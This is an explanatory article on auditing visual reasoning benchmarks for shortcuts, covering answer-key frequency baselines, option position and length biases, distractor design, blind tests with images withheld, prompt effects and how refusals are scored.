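# Auditing Visual Reasoning Benchmarks for Shortcuts: Answer Patterns, Ablation Studies and Repair

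## What a visual reasoning benchmark measures and how shortcuts get into it

A visual reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions about images or videos that researchers use to measure how well an AI system can see and reason about what it sees. Each item has an image or video, a question in ordinary language ("Is the cup to the left of the laptop?"), often a short list of options, and an entry in the answer key. The system is now usually a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. A script compares its answers with the key, and the score is the percentage it got right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and public leaderboards rank models by them.

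A benchmark counts a right answer the same however the model arrived at it. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, list some problems that a single percentage score can hide: questions that a model can answer without the image, wrong entries in the answer key, and option positions that reward guessing. An audit aims to find out how much of the score comes from these problems.

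### Questions from people and questions from templates

People write the questions in some benchmarks, and programs generate them in others. For *VQA* (visual question answering), Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) showed crowd workers photographs and clip-art scenes and told them to ask something that would stump a "smart robot" but that any person looking at the picture could easily answer. They collected three questions for each picture, and ten other workers answered each question. A model's answer earned full credit if at least three of the ten had given it, two thirds if two had, and one third if only one had. A multiple-choice version offered 18 options per question. Agrawal and colleagues got some of the wrong options, called distractors, by having people guess the answer without seeing the picture, so that common sense alone would not pick out the right option.

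Template benchmarks start from a scene graph, a structured list of an image's objects, their attributes and the relations between them, such as "left of", "holding" or, in video, "before". *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) uses scene graphs of 113,000 photographs. A program fills the blanks in one of 524 sentence patterns with details from a graph. From a red apple on a table it can produce "What color is the apple on the table, red or green?" To make a question with the answer "no", it swaps in something plausible but absent, so a girl eating cake yields "Is the girl eating ice cream?" The program generated 22 million questions, which Hudson and Manning cut to 1.7 million with a more even spread of answers. *AGQA* (2021) applies the same method to video, using graphs that also record actions and their order, so its questions can include "What were they twisting after sitting?"

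Templates let the builder control the answers. They also produce a great many near-identical sentences, which are easy for a model to learn from.

### Shortcuts, answer priors and chance

A shortcut is a cue that leads to the right answer without the ability the question is meant to test. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures that broke the pattern, because it had learned to rely on position rather than shape.

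Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the standard test but fails when conditions change. For auditing a benchmark, the definition has to be wider. A model that knows how tall refrigerators usually are will be right about most refrigerators in any test, but its answers don't show whether it can judge size from a picture.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes/no questions, and the right answer to 70 of them is "yes". The chance level, meaning the expected score of uniform random guessing among the options, is 50. A program that always says "yes", without using the question or the image, scores 70. It exploits the answer prior, which is how often each answer is correct across the benchmark. A model that scores 72 is 22 points above chance but only 2 points above that program.

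Answer priors also exist within types of question. Suppose 60 of the 100 questions begin with "Is there", and the answer to 54 of those is "yes". The other 40 begin with "Is the", and the answer to only 16 of those is "yes". A program that reads only the first two words of each question, then answers "yes" to the "Is there" questions and "no" to the rest, gets 54 + 24 = 78 questions right.

To find out whether a real model does something similar, researchers remove or scramble one part of the input, the annotations or the model, and measure how the score changes. This is called ablation, and the simplest case is removing the image.

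### Knowledge and statistical regularities

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shortcut that let a model answer correctly without looking at the image or video. Knowledge-based shortcuts come from the model's general training. For example, a model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from what it has learned about appliance dimensions. Statistical shortcuts come from regularities in the benchmark's own questions and answers. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about indoor videos, more than half of the counting questions have the answer 2. In CV-Bench, which includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them. A model could learn this pattern only from the benchmark or from data made in the same way, because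 books are not generally closer to cameras than other things.

Shortcuts that rely on factual knowledge and those that rely on a benchmark's quirks behave differently as models grow. Brown and colleagues tested three sizes of one family of vision-language models without images. Scores rose with the size of the language model on MMMU, a collection of college-level exam questions with figures, but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. This fits the idea that larger models know more facts, while a benchmark's quirks help only a model that has trained on similar questions.

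The distinction between answers learned from the dataset and answers learned beforehand is less sharp than the examples suggest. A model from 2015 had to learn from the dataset's training questions that the answer to "What color is the banana?" is "yellow", whereas a current language model has already learned this in pretraining. The distinction therefore often depends more on how a particular model got the answer than on the question itself. Some items fit neither category well. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) quotes a benchmark question, "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", whose wording gives the answer.

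### Where shortcuts come in

Some shortcuts come from the source pictures. Geirhos and colleagues note that cows mostly stand on grass, so a model can answer "cow" when it detects grass. Hudson and Manning note that most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden. Collecting more pictures from the same world does not remove the skew.

Templates also add shortcuts, even when the builders have balanced the answers. In the original AGQA, the answers to questions about whether something exists or happens were half "yes" and half "no", yet a model with no access to the video got 72.12% of them right. *AGQA 2.0* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2022) traced this to context inside the question. The builders had balanced all questions about holding a dish as one group. But in "Were they holding a dish before opening the refrigerator?", the mention of a refrigerator suggests the person is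 in a kitchen, where holding a dish is more likely. Once the builders balanced the answers separately for each such phrase, the accuracy of the model without video fell to 50.10%.

Wording can also reveal whether a question has a valid answer. Some benchmarks test whether a model notices when it doesn't, and their builders often make the unanswerable items with stock phrases or by deleting options. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that probes using only the question text separated answerable from unanswerable items almost perfectly in two parts of one such benchmark (99.77% and 100% on a measure where guessing gives 50%). In part of another benchmark, the builders' masking left visible traces in the images that gave away the unanswerable items.

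Human question writers also introduce shortcuts through their habits. They seldom ask "Do you see a ..." about something that isn't in the image. According to *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019), answering "yes" to every VQA question that begins this way gives 87% accuracy on those questions.

The best-documented habits come from natural language inference, a text-only task in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) studied SNLI, a dataset whose hypotheses were written by crowd workers. To contradict a premise, workers often used "nobody", "never" or "no". When they needed a hypothesis that followed, they often made the premise vaguer, for example by replacing "dog" with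 "animal". The instructions probably encouraged this, because their sample answer was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most typical of hypotheses with that label.

Having a language model do the writing does not solve this. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the benchmark researcher shash42 explains that artificially added wrong options tend to resemble one another, which can make the right answer stand out. According to the same post, a model can answer at least half of MMMU-Pro without the image, even though the MMMU questions that text-only models got right had been removed first. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) also names biases in machine-written questions as one reason models succeed without the image. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that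 classifiers that learned the giveaways in one language model's sentences did much better on other language models' sentences than on SNLI. If distractors behave like those sentences, switching to a different language model will not help much.

Finally, test questions leak into training data. The main evidence in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* is a comparison between vision-language models and the plain language models inside them, both without images. The largest gap it highlights is for Sphinx-X-MoE, which scored 43.6% on MMMU, while its language model scored 25.7%. Leakage during the visual training would explain this 17.9-point gap, but plain language models also often refuse such questions or answer in the wrong format, which would explain it too. With two worked examples in the prompt, the same language model scored 35.1%. The remaining 8.5 points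 could come from leakage and from anything else the model learned in visual training.

### From question-only baselines to language models

Researchers have tested datasets by hiding part of the input almost since visual question answering began. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reports that on DAQUAR, a small early dataset, a model got 17.15% right from the questions alone and 19.43% with the images. People who guessed without the images got 7.86%. Agrawal and colleagues found the same pattern on VQA, where their strongest question-only model scored 50.39% and their best model with images scored 57.75%. People scored 40.81% without the images and 83.30% with them.

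In both datasets, the trained model guessed better than people did, even though people have more common sense. The models had seen the training questions and learned which answers to expect, including the exact wording that the scoring accepts.

In 2018 researchers applied the same test to natural language inference. Gururangan and colleagues classified 67% of SNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69%, against 34% for always choosing the most common label, and beat that baseline on six of ten datasets. They also made an early distinction between background knowledge, which they said might count as part of understanding language, and learned irregularities in the data, which were harder to defend. The questions in a visual benchmark are meant to test sight, so answering them from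 background knowledge alone is also a shortcut.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure behind all these experiments. The experimenter chooses which part of the input to keep, removes everything else from the training and test sets, then trains a new model on what remains and tests it. They also explain that careful proofreading can't replace this procedure, because a person judges questions one at a time and these patterns appear only across the whole dataset.

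Large language models brought the problem back in a new form, because they score well without images even when they haven't been trained on the dataset. In 2024 Google's GeminiPro answered 42.9% of MMMU questions correctly without images, compared with 22.1% for random choice. Asadi and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) discarded 40.7% of the 23,250 questions in 18 popular benchmarks because models could answer them from the text. An auditor therefore needs to run two text-only tests, first on existing models as they are and then on a model trained on the benchmark.

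### The order of an audit

It makes sense to start with the checks that need no model and leave those that need edited scenes or repeated video runs until later.

| Step | What the auditor does | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the answer key | Counts answers, overall and by kind of question, and looks at option positions | Seconds, no model | How high can a program score without looking at anything? |
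| Withhold the image | Runs existing models on the questions alone (a blind test) | One extra run per model | How much can current models already answer without looking? |
| Train a text-only probe | Trains a model on some of the questions, without images, and tests it on the rest | Minutes on one GPU | How much could a model learn from the text? |
| Remove relations | Keeps the objects and deletes or scrambles the links between them | Edited inputs and new runs | Is a list of objects enough? |
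| Remove time | Replaces the video with a single frame, then with shuffled frames | Several video runs per model | Are several frames necessary, and does their order matter? |

The compute estimates are approximate. Degtiarev and colleagues run most of their checks on files saved from an ordinary evaluation, and only the blind test requires new model runs. Brown and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench in about 36 minutes on one GPU, which can be cheaper than a blind run of a large commercial model. For video, Rahman's *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) tests models on blank frames, then a single frame, then the full clip, and adds a run with the frames shuffled.

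Keeping to this order saves effort, but more importantly, it gives the auditor early results to compare the later ones against. For example, a simple text-only probe by Brown and colleagues scored 43.0% on VSI-Bench, which is hard to interpret without knowing that answering by frequency alone gives 34.0%. Deleting bad questions changes how often each remaining answer is correct, so after any repair the auditor goes back to the answer key and repeats the checks in order.

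## Checking the answer key for patterns

An auditor can check the answer key with a spreadsheet or a short script, using only the questions, the options and the correct answers. The aim is to find the highest score a program could get from simple rules, without using the image or understanding the questions.

Counting answers is useful only if the key is right, so it makes sense to first compare the key with any record the builders kept of how they got each answer. Sun, Rajaraman and colleagues did this in *ReSTI* (2026) for STI-Bench, a test of 2,064 five-option questions about distances, speeds and positions in videos. For 1,014 questions, the key disagreed with the detailed answer in the benchmark's own files. Many of these mismatches came from rounding or formatting, but 173 involved single numbers and were too large for rounding to explain. For one question, the detailed answer was 8.03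 degrees and option B was 8 degrees, but the key listed option C, 0 degrees. In addition, 32 questions contained the same option twice, and 25 contained the same number written in two ways.

### The frequency baseline

The simplest rule is to always give the most common answer. A better rule sorts the questions into groups, for example by question type, and gives the most common answer within each group. The score of this rule is the frequency baseline:

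baseline = Σ_g P(g) × max_a P(a | g)

Here P(g) is the share of questions that fall in group g, and max_a P(a | g) is the share of questions in that group that have the group's most common answer. In the earlier example, where the two groups are "Is there" and "Is the" questions, the baseline is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78, or 78%.

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) introduced VSI-Bench along with a baseline of this kind, using the benchmark's eight tasks as the groups. Seven of the twelve open-source models it tested scored below the baseline, so a program with no access to the videos would have ranked above them. A model that gets some information from the videos can still score below the baseline if it has never seen the answer key, because it doesn't know which answers are common.

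The frequency baseline also works for benchmarks that have no chance level because the model types an answer instead of choosing an option. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested models on computer-generated pictures, each with five questions meant to get steadily harder. Always giving the most common answer scored between 25.9% and 44.8%, depending on the question's place in the series.

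These differences were large enough to make a harder question look easier. For a picture of stacked blocks, the fourth question asks whether the stack will tip and, if so, at which joint. The fifth asks whether the stack would be stable without its top block, so it has only two possible answers. Across all kinds of pictures, the baseline was 27.5% for the fourth question and 41.4% for the fifth. The fifth question was supposed to be the hardest, but all sixteen models scored higher on it than on the fourth.

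Jawaid and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score:

adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

An adjusted accuracy of 0 means a model did no better than always giving the most common answer, and 1 means it answered perfectly. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 37.7% on the fourth question and 47.4% on the fifth. Adjusted with the average baselines above, these scores become about 0.14 and 0.10, so an apparent gain of almost ten points becomes a loss. Of the ten models the researchers accessed online, only three still did better on the fifth question after the correction.

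### Patterns inside a balanced benchmark

The baseline depends on how the auditor groups the questions, and a grouping that is too broad can miss a strong pattern. *AGQA*, the video benchmark with template questions, had already balanced its answers at two levels. It made "yes" and "no" equally common across all questions about whether something exists or happens, and then within the questions about each particular thing, such as holding a dish. Always giving the most common answer therefore scored 50% on these questions.

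Yet, as described earlier, a text-only version of the video question-answering model HCRN got 72.12% of these questions right, with help from phrases such as "before opening the refrigerator". With the videos, HCRN did hardly any better (72.22%).

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about whether someone was holding a dish. Half of the answers are "yes", and half of the questions mention a refrigerator.

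| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the refrigerator | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Doesn't mention it | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| All questions | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If all 100 questions form one group, the baseline is 50%. If the auditor splits them by whether they mention the refrigerator, the baseline rises to 0.5 × 36/50 + 0.5 × 36/50 = 72%. A program can get this score by answering "yes" when a question contains the word "refrigerator" and "no" otherwise. Splitting a group can never lower the baseline, because the program could still give the original group's answer in both parts.

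For AGQA 2.0, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues balanced the answers separately for each of these time phrases. This didn't fix questions about order, such as "Were they running before or after watching television?", which contain no such phrase. The researchers suspected that the remaining cues came from indirect descriptions of objects, so they also balanced the answers for each kind of description. After both changes, no text-only model scored above 51% on questions with two possible answers.

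Balancing by deletion removes a lot of questions. In the made-up example, balancing both rows deletes 22 "yes" questions from one and 22 "no" questions from the other, which leaves 56 of the original 100.

It is also useful to group questions by the objects they name. Brown and colleagues found that books are the closer object in 60 of 64 CV-Bench questions, while bookcases are never the closer object in 42 questions. Counting how often the answer is A or B could easily miss both patterns, since the builders can put these objects in either position. In VSI-Bench questions about the order in which things appear, some objects tend to come early or late in the correct answers, partly because several questions use the same video.

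Narrow groups can also produce patterns that aren't real. Suppose someone decides every yes/no answer by tossing a fair coin. On average, the formula still gives a baseline of 100% when each group has one question, 75% when each has two, 62% when each has ten, and 54% when each has a hundred, because one answer is usually more common by chance.

To avoid this, an auditor can find each group's most common answer in one half of the benchmark and score the rule on the other half. Ignoring very small groups also helps. When Brown and colleagues reported how often each object was the closer one, they left out objects that appeared in fewer than ten questions. The result for books can't be luck, because a fair coin would come up heads 60 or more times in 64 tosses less than once in a trillion attempts.

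### Numeric answers

When answers are numbers, the auditor should plot their distribution, overall and for each kind of object. *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench, reports that 53% of the original benchmark's counting answers are 2. This is partly because the original builders left out objects that appear only once, to avoid trivial questions, which made 2 the lowest possible answer. *ReVSI* brings back some questions with the answer 1 and adds others that ask for the total number of two kinds of object.

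Always answering "2" scores 62% on the original counting questions, even though only 53% of the answers are 2. The difference comes from partial credit. VSI-Bench measures an answer's error as a percentage of the true value and compares it with ten limits, from 50% down to 5%. The answer earns a tenth of the credit for each limit the error is below. If the true count is 3, answering "2" is off by 33%, which is below four of the limits, so it earns 40% of the credit. If the true count is 4 or more, answering "2" earns nothing. The extra nine points must therefore come from questions whose answer is 3, which would have to make up a little over a fifth of the total.

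Partial credit also means the most common answer isn't always the best one to repeat. Suppose that out of 100 counting questions, 34 have the answer 2, 33 have the answer 4 and 33 have the answer 5. Under VSI-Bench's rule, always answering "2" scores 34%, while always answering "4" scores 52.8% because it earns full credit when the answer is 4 and 60% credit when it is 5. An auditor should therefore try a range of constant answers and score each one with the benchmark's own rule.

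Measurement questions are easier to guess when the answers vary little within each kind of object. Brown and colleagues found that dishwashers in VSI-Bench have an average longest side of 90.4 cm, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. A program that always answers "90.4" for dishwashers gets full credit for any dishwasher within one standard deviation of the average. Radiators average 146.3 cm, with a standard deviation of 110.4 cm. Always answering "146.3" for radiators earns 20% credit for a radiator one standard deviation above the average and nothing for one that far below it.

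Many kinds of object in the benchmark vary little in size, as dishwashers do, while others, such as radiators, vary more. Giving the same answer to every object-size question scores 29.9%. A small statistical model scored 61.4% using only the kind of object and the sizes of such objects in other questions.

### The position, length and wording of the options

In a multiple-choice benchmark, the auditor should also count how often the correct option comes first, second and so on. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares how people and models group what they see, includes a task of picking the odd one out of three objects. One position held the correct object 39% of the time, so always choosing that position beat the 33% expected from random guessing. Several small models chose the same position almost every time, and their scores matched what always choosing that position would give.

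*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that language models placed the correct option unevenly when they wrote multiple-choice questions, including questions about images. Models trained to reason step by step did this less but still did it. A benchmark's builders can easily fix this by shuffling the options afterwards. The builders of VSI-Bench spread the correct letters as evenly as they could.

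Shuffling doesn't help if the correct option looks different from the others. Question writers often add details to the correct option to make sure it is right, which makes it longer. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) reports an audit of its own text-only questions, each with four options. The correct option was longer than all the others in over 55% of the questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The word "always" appeared 49 times, only in wrong options, and "may" appeared 13 times, only in correct ones.

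The builders rewrote 136 wrong options to make them longer, which lowered the accuracy of always choosing the longest option from 55% to 43.2%. That is still 18 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which is the right baseline. The builders instead pointed out that the rule would now fail more often than it succeeded. They also argued that any remaining advantage would help all models equally, so comparisons between models would still be valid.

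A benchmark in which correct options tend to be longer would help some models much more than others. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) rewrote the options of visual questions about birds, dogs, aircraft, cars and food to control their length. On the bird questions with the species named in the options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.2 points higher when the correct option was the long one than when it was the short one. The difference was 15.5 points for GPT-4o and 12.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

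Some of this difference may be legitimate, because a longer description gives a model more details to match with the picture. A fairer test keeps the correct option short and changes only the length of the wrong ones. When the bird questions described the species without naming them, GPT-4o scored 62.83% with four short options and 45.17% when the three wrong options were long. The extra details should have made the wrong options easier to rule out, so a preference for longer options better explains the drop.

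### When the distractors reveal the answer

Benchmark builders sometimes choose distractors to defeat guessing. *STAR* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of about 60,000 four-option questions on short videos of people at home. The questions cover what someone did, in what order, what they will do next and what they would be able to do.

The builders resampled the questions to even out the answers within each of these types. They kept only verbs and nouns that appear in several combinations, because a word that nearly always goes with one other word, as in "grasp doorknob", makes the rest of the answer easy to guess. They also included the most common answer for that kind of question as one of the distractors. Always choosing the most common answer then scored 12.90% to 19.45%, depending on the question type, well below the 25% expected from random guessing.

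Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that their design worked, and the design does defeat that rule. But a score well below chance is also a cue. Suppose the most common answer is always one of the four options and is right only 12.9% of the time. A program that avoids it and chooses at random from the other three would score (100 − 12.9) / 3, or about 29%. In general, if one recognizable option out of k is right with probability p, avoiding it gives a score of (1 − p) / (k − 1), which is better than chance whenever p is less than 1/k. To remove the cue, the builders would need the common answer to be right in a quarter of the questions that offer it.

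The table compares this rule with a version of the language model BERT that Wu and colleagues trained on the questions and options without the videos. The middle column is calculated as if every question had the most common answer among its options.

| Question type | Always choose the most common answer | Always avoid it | BERT without video |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone did | 19.09% | 27.0% | 32.68% |
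| The order of events | 19.45% | 26.9% | 34.21% |
| What they will do next | 12.90% | 29.0% | 29.98% |
| What they could do | 18.31% | 27.2% | 29.26% |

Avoiding the common answer would explain four of the five points by which BERT beat chance on questions about what someone will do next, though the results don't show whether BERT did this. On questions about the order of events, the same rule would explain less than two of the nine points, so BERT must have used other cues in the text.

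Wu and colleagues also say that the options have no bias because choosing at random scored about 25%. That check can't detect bias, because random guessing among four options scores 25% on average even if the correct answer is always A.

The options can also give away the answer through how they differ from one another. Suppose a puzzle asks which shape completes a pattern, and the correct answer is a large black circle. The builder makes each distractor by changing one attribute of the correct answer:

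| Option | Size | Color | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | Black | Circle |
| B | Large | Black | Circle |
| C | Large | White | Circle |
| D | Large | Black | Square |

Three of the four options are large, three are black and three are circles. Only option B, the correct answer, has all three of these majority values, so a program can find it without seeing the puzzle. No single attribute identifies the answer, since picking a large shape at random is right only a third of the time. The builder could avoid the problem by offering a large black circle, a large white square, a small black square and a small white circle. Each value then appears twice, and any two options differ in exactly two attributes.

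Sun and colleagues found an answer pattern while rebuilding STI-Bench. Some of its questions ask for an object's size, position and rotation, so each option is a list of numbers. When a program created the wrong options one field at a time, choosing the most common value in each field gave the right answer to all 314 of these questions.

Answer options that are single numbers can have the same problem. In the original STI-Bench, choosing the middle value of the five options was right for 46.9% of 1,129 questions with numeric answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. This happens when a benchmark builder tends to put wrong values on both sides of the true one. Putting them all on one side is no better, because the right answer is then always the smallest or the largest. The right answer was the smallest option in all 81 questions about how far the camera turned in one set of driving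 videos.

These results show how much of the score is available without the video, but as Sun and colleagues point out, they don't prove that any model used such a rule. An auditor can check for these patterns by sorting the numeric options and counting how often the right answer is in each place. For options with several attributes, the auditor can count how often the right answer shares the most with the others. After Sun and colleagues rebuilt the questions about size, position and rotation by varying all the fields together, the best options-only rule they tried scored 22.61%.

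## Testing models with the image withheld

After checking the answer key, the auditor can run a blind test, in which an existing model answers the questions without the images. This shows how well the model can score by combining patterns in the benchmark with what it has learned elsewhere.

The auditor runs the model first with the images and then without them, keeping the questions, options, prompt, settings and scoring script the same. The vision gap is the score with images minus the score without them. A model that scores 70% with images and 50% without them has a vision gap of 20 points.

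An auditor who withholds the image has to decide what to put in its place, what to tell the model, how to score refusals, and whether to allow tools that could open the image file. Each choice can change the result.

### What to put in the image's place

The simplest method is to send only the text, but some models can't run without an image. In a blind test of 960 questions, *HumanVQA* (2026) used text alone where possible and gave the eight models that needed an image a plain gray one of the original size. Accuracy was 49–60% without the images and 57–94% with them.

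Replacing an image with a gray one can give different results from removing it. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model on geometry problems with figures. The model solved 17.5% of them with the figures, 9.0% with gray images and 6.8% with no image. An audit that compares several models should therefore withhold the image in the same way for each.

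The auditor can also replace the image with a black image, random noise or the wrong photograph. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) compared all three on nine open models and 1,000 questions. The wrong photographs contained none of the objects mentioned in the question. The table shows results for six of the models. For black images and noise, it gives the share of questions for which the model made up an answer instead of refusing. For wrong photographs, it gives the share for which the model described objects that the question implied but the photograph didn't show.

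| Model | Black image | Noise | Wrong photograph | Accuracy with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.3% | 14.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 9.4% | 9.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 67.9% | 15.1% | 72.1% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 79.1% | 37.1% | 71.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 37.8% | 68.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 52.3% | 54.2% | 66.9% |

Models with similar accuracy behaved very differently without the right image, and their behavior also depended on what replaced it. The two Qwen2.5 models made up answers about equally often when given black images, but the smaller model did so seven times as often as the larger when given noise.

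Showing a model the wrong photograph also differs from withholding the image, because a wrong photograph can mislead a model that looks at it. Suppose the question is "What color is the car?" and the photograph shows a car of another color. A model that looks at the photograph will report the wrong color, while one that ignores it may guess the right one. The score therefore doesn't measure how well a model can answer from the text alone.

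Giving a model the wrong image tests whether it detects the mismatch, which is hardest to detect when the image is of the expected kind. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave models black images, images from the same field (such as a different chest X-ray) and images from another field. Before any special training, the models gave unsupported answers in 45% to 88% of these cases.

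Responses to images from the same field are also harder to score, because these images may happen to show what the question asks about. Ahmed and colleagues found only two likely cases of this in 3,000 training pairs, but their two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to same-field images, compared with 13 of 140 responses to black images.

### What models do when the image is missing

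In the *Mirage* study from Stanford, Asadi and colleagues first tested whether models detect a missing image. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as X-rays, license plates and paintings, and sent them to the models without the images. They used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage, meaning the model had described an image it never received.

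The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of images they had not been given more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas license plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked about the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Ordinary prompt wording made mirages more common. When the researchers added a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rate sharply. The same models noticed missing images more often in their public chat apps than when the researchers accessed them through code, as benchmark scripts do. An auditor who tries a few questions in a chat app can therefore underestimate how often mirages occur in benchmark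 runs.

Asadi and colleagues then ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). The runs without images kept the normal prompts, most of which told the model to answer based on the image or video.

The average of 70–80% mentioned earlier is each model's score without images divided by its score with them. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were toward the top. The researchers also trained a small text-only model that beat radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark.

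The paper also reports that, on every benchmark, each model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them. Its own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, the model got 335 of 1,042 questions right without images (32.1%) and scored 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

### What to tell the model

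Benchmark builders who look for questions that don't need the image often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. To test this approach, Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 twice without images on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. They used the normal prompt in one run, and in the other they added that the image "has been removed for this question" and asked for the model's best guess and a reason.

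GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks with the guessing prompt, which told it the image was missing, than with the normal prompt. On MMMU-Pro, the normal prompt gave the higher score in 23 of 30 subjects and the guessing prompt in five, with two ties. An audit that uses only the guessing prompt can therefore understate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that when a model assumes it has an image, it draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when guessing. They acknowledge that this is an inference. Asking for a "best guess" may instead have led the model to reason less carefully. The comparison covers only one model, so the guessing prompt might not lower every model's score.

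*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) cites the result from *Mirage* as the reason for leaving out images without telling the models. Auditors who have the resources should run the test both with and without telling the models that the image is missing, and report the results separately.

The prompt should also name the benchmark in both runs or in neither. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned the benchmarks' patterns from public data, including leaked test questions.

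### How to score refusals and invalid answers

Most scoring scripts count a refusal as a wrong answer. A low blind score can therefore mean that the questions need the image or that the model declined to guess. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 four-option questions and gets 20 of the other 40 right. Its blind score is 20%, which is below the chance level of 25%, even though it was right on half of the questions it answered. The auditor should report the number of refusals, then ask the model to choose an option for those questions.

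A scoring script can also count a refusal as a right answer. In Hong and Quan's study, a model that refused a yes/no question typically answered that there was no such object and that the image was completely black. If the script reads only the "no" and the right answer is "no", it marks the refusal correct.

Hong and Quan had to correct their paper because of how it treated refusals. They wanted to know whether models recognize a black image and answer anyway. They blacked out the image and measured how much more likely sentences such as "The image is completely black" became, and how much the model's next-word predictions changed. If both measures passed a threshold, they checked whether the model had refused or answered.

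The corrected results cover 9,000 model-question pairs. In 28.1% of them, the model passed both thresholds and still made up an answer, while in 47.8% it passed both and refused. In 18.6%, the black image made the warning sentences more likely but barely changed the model's predictions. In the remaining 5.6%, the black image didn't make those sentences much more likely.

Earlier versions of the paper put the share of made-up answers at 75.9% and the share of refusals at zero. They counted an answer as made up if the model assigned it a higher probability than a stock refusal sentence. But a model nearly always assigns its own response a higher probability than a fixed sentence, even when that response is a refusal, so this method counted 4,299 refusals as made-up answers. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the correction lowered the share of made-up answers from 98.9% to 0.9%.

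Answers in the wrong format cause a similar problem. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) uses pairs of images for which the same question has opposite answers. Without the images, the two questions are identical, so a model that always gives the same valid answer scores 50%, and its vision gap can be at most 50 points. One model had a gap of 65.6 points, which is possible only because some of its blind answers were invalid. Its gap therefore reflected both its ability to see and its ability to follow the answer format.

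Models don't always try to answer without the image. *Seeing Is Solving* reports a test of six models on 376 school mathematics problems that reviewers had judged impossible to solve without the figure. The best model got a little over half of them right with the figures, but when the figures were withheld, the models mostly refused to answer and rarely guessed correctly. General knowledge doesn't help much with these problems because essential information, such as a length or an angle, appears only in the figure.

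### Whether the model can still open the file

Many evaluations now let models run code and open files. In one task from Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which tests models on scientific images, GPT-6 Astra checked the size of the image file, opened it, made a copy four times as large and looked at the copy before answering. Removing the image from the prompt would not withhold it if the model could still find the file.

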